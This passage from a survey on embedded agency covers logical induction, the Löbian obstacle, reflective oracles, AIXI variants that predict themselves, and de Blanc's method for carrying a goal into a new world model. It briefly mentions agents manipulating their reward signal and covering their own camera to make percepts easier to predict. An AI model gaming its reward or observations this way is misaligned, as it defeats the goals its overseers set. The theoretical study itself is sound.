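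Researchers therefore knew that they could not have every property they wanted, but the theorem did not determine which to give up. They also struggled to combine properties that might be compatible. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports on a year of work on two of these. One is respecting logical relationships early, so that if exactly one of three sentences is true, their probabilities add up to about one before anyone can prove which it is. The other is falling back on statistics, for example by giving about 10% probability to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7. MIRI's researchers had found ways to get each property alone, but had difficulty getting both at once.

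Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desirable properties from this literature. They explain that listing properties was a common tactic because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. They designed their method to have just two of the seventeen: a computer can carry it out, and no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from it. They proved that it also has ten of the others.

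### The logical induction criterion

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting. If a person's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem the person doesn't can do the same, so a person would have to know all of logic to be safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement to safety from bookmakers with limited computing time.

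In this setup, every sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$, the reasoner sets a price $P_n(\phi)$ between $0 and $1 for every sentence $\phi$, and must buy or sell shares at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A separate program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list $D_n$ of theorems. For instance, $D_n$ might contain everything that the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters.

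A trader is a program that places orders each day. Its running time on day $n$ may grow no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but they must change continuously with the prices. This excludes a trader that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more.

Garrabrant and colleagues also need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved yet. They use plausible worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day $n$ if the labels agree with the theorems in $D_n$ and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". With $T_i(\overline{P})$ for the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, the trader's net worth on day $n$ according to a world $W$ is

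$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{P})\Big)$$

The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the deductive process takes until day $10n$ to find its output for input $n$. On day $n$ a careless reasoner prices the sentences "the output for input $n$ is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" at 20 cents each. Exactly one of them is true, so the three shares together are worth $1 but cost 60 cents. A trader buys one share of each on day 1, waits for the answer, and buys again on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

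| Day | Profit from earlier shares | Cost of new shares | Net worth in the worst plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | $0.60 | −$0.60 |
| 10 | $0.40 | $0.60 | −$0.20 |
| 100 | $0.80 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 1,000 | $1.20 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

In the worst plausible world, all three new shares are worthless. That world is impossible, but the theorems published so far don't rule it out. The trader is never down by more than 60 cents and its profit grows forever, so it exploits the prices.

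The trader has to wait between purchases. If it bought three shares every day, on day 100 it would have $4 of profit from the first ten inputs and $54 tied up in the other ninety. Its net worth in the worst plausible world would be −$50 and would keep falling, so it would not meet the definition.

A more careful trader would buy in proportion to the gap between the total price and $1, and stop when the gap closed. If a gap of some fixed size keeps coming back, a trader can make unlimited profit from it, so a logical inductor's three prices must approach a total of $1, even if the program's outputs take far too long to compute.

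### An algorithm that meets the criterion

It isn't obvious that the market can set prices no trader can exploit, because traders react to the prices. The hardest case is a sentence about its own price, such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". Traders should buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. The problem can be solved if the amount each trader buys or sells varies continuously with the price, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

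The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues first lists every permitted trader by pairing each possible program with each possible polynomial time limit. It runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget in a plausible world. It then merges them all into one trader, giving trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the merged trader can't lose more than 2 dollars in total. Trader $k$ joins only on day $k$, which keeps each day's work finite. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too.

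Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the merged trader's order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The theorem implies that a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping prices between zero and $1, leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds one close enough.

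The merged trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on over all days, which never exceeds $1, so it can't exploit the prices, and neither can any trader on the list. The weights keep the total finite, as Solomonoff's do, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this a Solomonoff-style approach.

### What the criterion guarantees

Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ whose proofs take much longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_n(\phi_n)$ then approaches one. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next one before he could prove it. The argument is the same as for the three shares. If the prices kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, earn at least a cent and repeat.

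They also prove that a logical inductor falls back on statistics where it finds no better pattern. For example, a sequence of digits of π may be so far out that nobody can compute them in time. If no permitted betting strategy can pick out the places where a 7 is more or less likely, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A single criterion thus gives both properties that MIRI's researchers had previously achieved only separately.

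Sentences about the inductor's own prices cause no contradiction. If each day has a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents, the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents and get so close that no trader can predict which side they will fall on.

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues put no useful limit on how many days a logical inductor needs before its errors become small. They prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23, because nobody can make unlimited money from one bad day. Unlike Solomonoff's score, which can show that one predictor is better than another, the criterion is pass or fail, so it can't show which of two logical inductors reasons better on day 23.

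The algorithm wastes computing power and has no way to choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also had to give up a property on Sawin and Demski's list: if Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it, its price settles below $1, however many even numbers the deductive process checks.

Garrabrant and colleagues say they limited traders to polynomial time for mathematical convenience, and that a stricter limit would give less capable inductors that run faster. One could also object that this limit is arbitrary, but as with Solomonoff's choice of weights, a different limit would give a different problem that is just as exact. They claim only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning, and their evidence is that many separately proposed properties follow from it.

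*An Untrollable Mathematician* continues the work on logical priors by describing one for a reasoner that updates on proofs as it sees them. Nobody can push the reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence arbitrarily close to zero or one by choosing the order of the proofs, because the sentence always has at least a minimum chance of being drawn next.

### The Löbian obstacle

One item on the agenda, the Löbian obstacle, was a precisely defined difficulty from the start. It concerns an agent deciding whether to build a smarter successor. Because the successor would be smarter, the agent can't work out everything it will do. The agent would like to reason that the successor acts only on what it can prove, that it uses the same axioms as the agent, and that whatever those axioms prove is true.

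Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks the last step. If a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that a particular sentence, if provable in the system, is true, then it can prove the sentence itself. An agent that fully trusted its own axioms, by proving this about every sentence, could therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones, which would make the axioms worthless.

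Researchers could recognize this problem without inventing a criterion, and anyone could check whether a proposed agent had it. The agenda's question was still partly informal, since it asked how agents could gain "very high confidence" in similar agents and didn't specify how much was enough. But Soares and Fallenstein could already point to partial solutions in simplified logical models. Sawin and Demski's theorem was equally exact, but it only ruled out a combination of properties, and researchers still had to choose which properties mattered.

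Logical induction later gave a weaker kind of self-trust that avoids the contradiction. A logical inductor for arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. But for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols approaches one as $n$ increases. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove, roughly, that an inductor already gives a sentence a probability of about 95% or more, conditional on later giving it at least 95%. These results concern beliefs, so they don't yet explain how an agent should decide whether to build its successor.

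### What naturalized induction gained

Soares and Fallenstein had written that a theory of logical uncertainty "seems necessary to formalize the problem of naturalized induction". Soares's small version of Solomonoff's predictor ruled out any world that took too long for it to simulate, including the one it was in. Logical induction removes this difficulty. A logical inductor can assign a probability to a program's output without running the program, as long as it can write down the question, even if the program computes the inductor's own probabilities. It can therefore reason about worlds that take more computation to run than it does.

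A logical inductor can also learn from observations. In a shorter paper on the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that logical inductors perform "universal empirical induction given enough time to think". To see how, add a new symbol to the language for each bit that a sensor might produce, with no axioms about any of them. Write $M(\sigma)$ for the probability that a Solomonoff-style simplicity prior gives to a string of bits $\sigma$, and $P_\infty(\sigma)$ for the price that the inductor approaches for the same string. Then for some fixed positive number $C$ and every string,

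$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$$

The inductor's eventual probabilities therefore give some weight to every hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory, and the same prices cover both the sensor's future readings and the output of a known program. However, $P_\infty$ is the limit of those prices as thinking time grows without bound, and no reasoner reaches it on any particular day.

Soares's three questions about environments, scoring and the prior remained open. The inductor assigns probabilities to sentences about programs, but deciding which of those programs describe a world that runs the inductor still requires a bridge rule. Unlike an embedded agent, the inductor also receives theorems on a fixed schedule, has memory that nothing can damage, and gets more computing time every day, forever.

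The logical induction criterion also assumes that the reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in the language, so it can't improve its record by avoiding the hard ones. An agent that covers its own camera can improve its record that way, and the criterion gives no way to score it.

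## Reflective oracles and versions of AIXI that predict themselves

Logical induction lets a reasoner with limited time reason about worlds it can't compute. Other researchers kept the unlimited computing power of Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, and looked for a set of environments large enough to include the agent. They started in 2015 with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, and by 2025 they had agents whose hypotheses cover their own actions.

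### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about itself

Soares's small inductor ruled itself out because it ran longer than any program it considered. Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains that Solomonoff's predictor would need a halting oracle, a device that determines whether a program will ever finish. But a halting oracle works only for programs that don't use one themselves, so it can't help predict what the predictor will do.

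An environment could always output whichever bit a Solomonoff predictor considers less likely. This rule is short, and somebody could apply it to a real predictor. But none of Solomonoff's hypotheses follows it, because that would require computing the predictor's own probabilities, which are uncomputable. The guarantee that the predictions converge to the truth therefore doesn't apply.

AIXI, too, lies outside the set of environments it considers. A quantity is limit computable if some program can output a series of guesses that settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not limit computable. They also describe a limit computable version that accepts slightly less than the highest expected reward. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,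 note that even this version lies outside the set of environments AIXI considers. So if two AIXIs share a world, each gives zero probability to the environment it faces.

### A program that does the opposite

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced the halting oracle with one that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question has the form "is the probability that program $T$ returns 1 on input $x$ greater than $p$?" Write $\lambda_T^O(b\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ returns the bit $b$ when it uses the oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if, for every question,

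$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. It has similar freedom when $T$ might never return an output.

The standard test is a program that uses the oracle to check whether its own chance of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer to this query is always wrong. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, so that the program returns 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above one half, the definition would require $q=1$, which would make $1-q$ zero. If it were below one half, the definition would require $q=0$, which would make $1-q$ one. The only consistent value is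 $q=1/2$, because the program's chance of returning 1 is then exactly one half and the oracle may randomize.

The odds of the oracle's coin toss depend on the threshold. If the program asks about a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that the program must return 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle answers yes 30% of the time. The oracle meets the threshold exactly, whereas a logical inductor's prices only approach it in a similar puzzle.

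Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can satisfy the definition for every program at once, but their proof doesn't construct it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their method lists all possible questions and fills in a table of rough answers to the first $k$. It runs the programs for $k$ steps to check whether any answer breaks the rules, then moves on to $k+1$ questions with more precise answers, and backtracks when it can't find answers that pass the check. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the method can backtrack to it only finitely many times, and every answer eventually settles.

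### Games between agents that share an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action without simulating the world it is in. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe a world program that pays $20 if the agent inside it chooses action 0 and $15 if it chooses action 1. The agent builds a coin-flipping program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{action 1}) - u(\text{action 0}) + 1}{2}$$

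and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If $20 is worth 0.8 to the agent and $15 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0.

This still works when the world contains other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly in this game, because the loser could then win by switching. If they try to simulate each other, they never finish. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle.

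Assuming that agents share an oracle is a problem when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two drivers have to choose a side of the road. Under one reflective oracle they both keep left, and under another they both keep right. Agents that share an oracle are therefore coordinated before they meet. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, concedes that it is "hard to see" how to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle.

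The reflective version of Solomonoff induction allows every program that uses the oracle as a hypothesis. Some of these programs may never produce a bit, so Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use the oracle to replace each one with a program that always does. The resulting predictor also uses the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses. It converges to perfect predictions in every environment that such a program can compute, including the one that outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, where it settles on a probability of one half. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and roughly speaking it plays a Nash equilibrium if it learns that it is in such a world. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems will have to predict one another under logical uncertainty.

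### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and learn about each other by Bayesian updating. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, an assumption Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

This assumption is hard to satisfy with a large set of strategies. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed turn, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last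 move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. Adding it to the set changes what the other player believes, and so changes that player's best reply too. Researchers had solved the problem only for small examples, and Hutter listed it as open in 2009.

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with the set of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The set also contains any Bayesian mixture of these environments and the best policy for that mixture, because the agent can compare two actions with a single oracle query. The set therefore includes the agents that reason about it, so nobody has to keep adding their best replies.

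The solution doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian agent will act well in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of Matching Pennies who don't know what game they are in. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the time, while the other always plays heads and wins one third of the time. Either could win every turn by responding to the other's pattern. But each started with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else or finds out that it is wrong.

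Thompson sampling fixes this. The agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real, which leads it to explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, they get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that they may still not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

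### Self-AIXI and Joint AIXI

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but it doesn't have to predict its own actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that does predict its own actions. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. It values each action by assuming that its later behavior will match its predictions, and takes the action with the highest value. Under some conditions, its behavior approaches AIXI's. One condition is that its own policy is among the policies it considers, and Catt and the others didn't prove that this was possible. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor showed in 2025 that reflective oracles make it possible, and Meulemans and colleagues found a similar result independently.

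Self-AIXI keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so it never treats its own action as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that does, which they call Joint AIXI. They write the agent's actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as one alternating sequence and apply Solomonoff's predictor to all of it. Other researchers had usually assumed that this simple approach would fail, but nobody had proved it.

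Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now predicts actions as well as percepts. If $h$ is the history so far and $w_i$ is the starting weight of $\nu_i$, then Joint AIXI predicts the percept $e$ that would follow action $a$ with

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

The self-predicting agent plans for the highest expected reward under the weighted predictions of its hypotheses. The weights depend on the action the agent is considering, so a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned that action a high probability. In ordinary AIXI, the hypotheses receive the action as an input and don't predict it, so the action leaves the weights unchanged.

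Here is an invented example with two hypotheses. In both of them, the reward is the same whatever the agent does:

| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent picks action 1 | Reward | Starting weight | Weight given action 1 | Weight given action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous world | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean world | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from action 1 and 0.1 from action 0, so it picks action 1, even though it is certain that its choice has no effect on the reward. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by the reward you would expect on learning that you had taken it, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes.

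Wyeth and Hutter test Joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, which has two actions, 0 and 1, and returns the action as the reward. They use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. For some of these sequences, Solomonoff's predictor never becomes permanently confident about the copied bits. So for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's predictor fails to learn that the reward copies the action. AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward copies the action, and the weight of that hypothesis doesn't depend on which actions occur.

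Normalizing the predictor removes the failure. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than one, because some programs never output another bit. Normalizing divides each probability by their sum. If the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct bit, 0 to the wrong bit and 0.4 to no next bit, normalizing raises the 0.6 to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the history continues forever. They think a similar result for environments with randomness is unlikely, but leave the question open.

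Together, the two theorems show that the original predictor fails in the copying environment because it keeps giving weight to the possibility that its history is about to end. The failure can't come from expecting the wrong bit, since the normalized predictor's probability for that bit shrinks to zero. Normalizing fixes the problem by ruling out the possibility that the history ends. This is an awkward repair for an agent that should take its own destruction into account, though the agent could still represent death as zero reward forever.

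Wyeth and Hutter proved that the predictor can fail, but not that the agent does. Their proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, in a sequence that no program can compute. They made this assumption because Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, which left them without useful guarantees about the actions. But Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. They say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

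Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI resolves these problems neatly, because its hypotheses include the process that produces its own actions. They call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach, partly because a limit-computable oracle makes it possible to approximate the agent. They think its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

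### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict its actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe $\lambda$, assigns a probability to every possible history of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and everything around it, including any other agents. The agent starts with a weight for each universe and updates the weights after each of its actions and each percept. Its combined prediction $\rho$ gives it a model of itself, $\rho(a\mid h)$, and a model of its environment, $\rho(e\mid ha)$.

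The agent chooses the policy that would earn the most reward in its environment model. Meulemans and colleagues call this an embedded best response. This method requires $\rho$ to give every possible history a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't work out what would follow an action it was sure it wouldn't take. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

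Their standard case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy is 90% likely to make the same choice it does, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that considers its copy's choice independent of its own always expects more from defecting.

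Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favors such connections between agents. As an invented example, suppose a world takes 500 bits to describe and an agent takes 1,000. A universe with two unrelated agents then takes 2,500 bits, but one with two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 1,500, because the program can reuse the agent's code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their simplicity prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

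They could have used causal decision theory, which in their setting means updating the weights only on percepts. They give two reasons for using the evidential rule instead. It allows new ways to cooperate, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. These reasons don't establish that the rule is correct. The same rule made Joint AIXI pick action 1 in the table above, where the agent's choice made no difference.

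They prove that if the real universe is among the agent's hypotheses, then with probability one its predictions approach the true probabilities for the whole future. The proof doesn't require the world to be stable or repetitive, so the other agents in it may be learning too. Meulemans and colleagues then prove that several such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. These beliefs may be false. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarities.

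All of this depends on a grain of truth. The real universe contains an agent that plans with $\rho$, so $\rho$ has to include universes that contain $\rho$. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this first by extending reflective oracles to universes, and then by introducing the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs can consult and whose hypotheses include those programs. This definition is circular, because changing the predictor changes what the programs do, which changes what it should predict about them. The predictor must therefore still be right once the programs are using it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists for a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes.

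They also add an appendix of desiderata for a Bayesian theory of embedded universal intelligence.

*From AGI to ASI*, a survey from June 2026, credits Meulemans and colleagues with addressing two shortcomings of AIXI, which can't consider itself part of its environment and can't consider other AIXIs there. That is fair if being part of the environment means being among one's own hypotheses, but Soares was asking for more than that.

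### The channels that remain

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists the grain-of-truth problem and naturalized induction separately. The agents described here show why, because they all still interact with the world in turns, sending an action and receiving a percept through output and input channels. Orseau and Ring's earlier model has no such channels, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

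This work partly answers Soares's question about environments. The set of environments consists of every program that can use the oracle or the inductor, including worlds that contain the agent. But researchers don't have to define what it means for a world to run an algorithm. In the 2015 work on games, the world program calls the agent's program directly, and the agent is also given a model of what would happen under each action. In Meulemans and colleagues' work, the agent's actions and percepts are already labeled in every universe. The researchers therefore supply the bridge rule that Soares's question about embedding was meant to explain.

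The set also isn't guaranteed to contain reality, as Soares wanted it to be. In their work on games, Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent's own oracle is enough to compute the laws of physics. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor note that for any probability distribution there is some reflective oracle that makes it computable. But an agent has no reason to expect that its own oracle is the right one.

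The prior is the usual one over programs, so the laws of a world and the bridge rule both count toward a hypothesis's complexity, as Bensinger proposed. In the work on universes, the agent's behavior counts too. But the example of the two players stuck in their routines shows that a prior can contain a grain of truth and still prevent an agent from learning to act well. Leike and colleagues say they can't prove convergence for Bayesian agents in unknown games without further assumptions about the prior.

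The scoring has changed least. An agent's score depends on how well it predicts its next percept or how much reward it collects through the percept channel. An agent can still make its percepts easier to predict by covering its camera, and the theory includes no penalty for doing so.

In the Heating Up game, an agent that thinks too hard destroys the prizes. The new agents can learn that action X usually comes with overheating and no reward, because a single program generates both the actions and the percepts in a universe. But in Meulemans and colleagues' formula, the value of a policy depends only on how likely it makes each action, not on how the agent computes the policy, so Soares's complaint about the Legg-Hutter measure still applies.

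An agent using the embedded best response can expect Bensinger's anvil to destroy it and still value its work afterwards as if the anvil were harmless. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its weight to universes where a falling anvil destroys it, after which the only action that ever occurs is "do nothing". It considers a plan to drop the anvil on itself and then go back to work. To value the plan, it calculates the reward that follows the actions "drop" and "work". "Work" can follow "drop" only in the universes with the other 1% of the weight, where the anvil does no damage, so the agent uses only those universes to value its work after the drop. This follows from the definition of the ideal agent, and Meulemans and colleagues also define more practical agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead. Self-AIXI's rule avoids the mistake because it takes the later actions from the agent's predictions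 about itself. An agent that expected to do nothing after the anvil fell would count the lost reward, provided it had learned to expect this before dropping the anvil.

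## De Blanc's 2011 procedure for carrying a goal into a new model

The agents built on reflective oracles collect reward through a percept channel, so their designers never face ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model. Peter de Blanc worked on an early version of that problem at MIRI. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he considered an agent that starts with a model its programmers wrote and later replaces it with a better one. He called the resulting difficulty an ontological crisis and proposed a calculation to resolve it.

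### How an agent loses its goal

De Blanc writes a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state in the agent's ontology. Programmers can write such a function by hand only if they understand the ontology, so they will probably start with one they designed themselves. An agent that can never improve on that ontology is not very powerful, but when an agent adopts a new one, its utility function has no values for the new states. In this situation, called an ontological crisis, the agent can predict what its actions will do but can't tell which results are better until it translates its goal into the new ontology.

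De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can write the goal in terms of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum ontology, that ontology may not include atoms. He describes this case but doesn't work through it.

AIXI never has this problem, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same whatever theory it holds about their causes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because such an agent may try to manipulate its reward signal. He would rather have programmers specify a family of ontologies in advance, write the utility function for one of them, and translate it into all the others before turning on the agent. The agent would then always have a goal, but the programmers would still need a way to translate the utility function.

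### The two maps and their score

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. On each turn the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each transition between states under action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ have the same actions and observations but may have different numbers of states.

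To translate the goal, he looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. Because a new state may not match any single old state, $\phi$ gives each new state $j$ a probability $\phi_{ij}$ of counting as old state $i$. The new utility of $j$ is then the average

$$U'(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i)$$

De Blanc has three requirements for $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different labels, $\phi$ should match them up exactly. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should match them up almost exactly. He thinks the last requirement matters because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other.

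He also needs a second map, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse, to go from old states to new ones. With both maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there, and translates the result back. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so that these roundabout predictions come as close as possible to the direct ones:

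$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The first sum compares predictions about states, and the last two terms compare predictions about observations. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each of those two terms, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.) $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. If the true probabilities are $p_i$ and the approximate ones are $q_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if any $q_i$ is zero where $p_i$ is not.

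### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc calculates only one example, in which an agent is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

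He searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. Different starting values led to different results, so he ran the search ten times and kept the best one. The table shows his $\phi$, with the utilities it gives for his goal and for a second, invented goal under which the four old squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4.

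| New square | Old square it counts as | Utility for de Blanc's goal | Utility for the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what de Blanc expected.

The map $\phi^{-1}$ sends the old end squares to the new end squares. It sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715, to new square 3 with 0.270 and to new square 1 with 0.014. It sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, to new square 3 with 0.283 and to new square 1 with 0.001.

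These numbers are enough to check part of the score by hand. In the new model, an agent that moves right from square 2 always reaches square 3. Predicting this move through the old model means translating new square 2 to old square 2, moving right to old square 3, and translating back. This gives new square 3 a probability of only 0.283, with most of the rest on new square 4, so the penalty is −ln 0.283, or about 1.26. For a move right from square 4, the prediction through the old model is exactly right and the penalty is zero.

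De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is true for the end squares but not for the middle of the new corridor. New square 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only about 0.28 (0.503 × 0.270 + 0.496 × 0.283), and is more likely to come back as square 2 or square 4.

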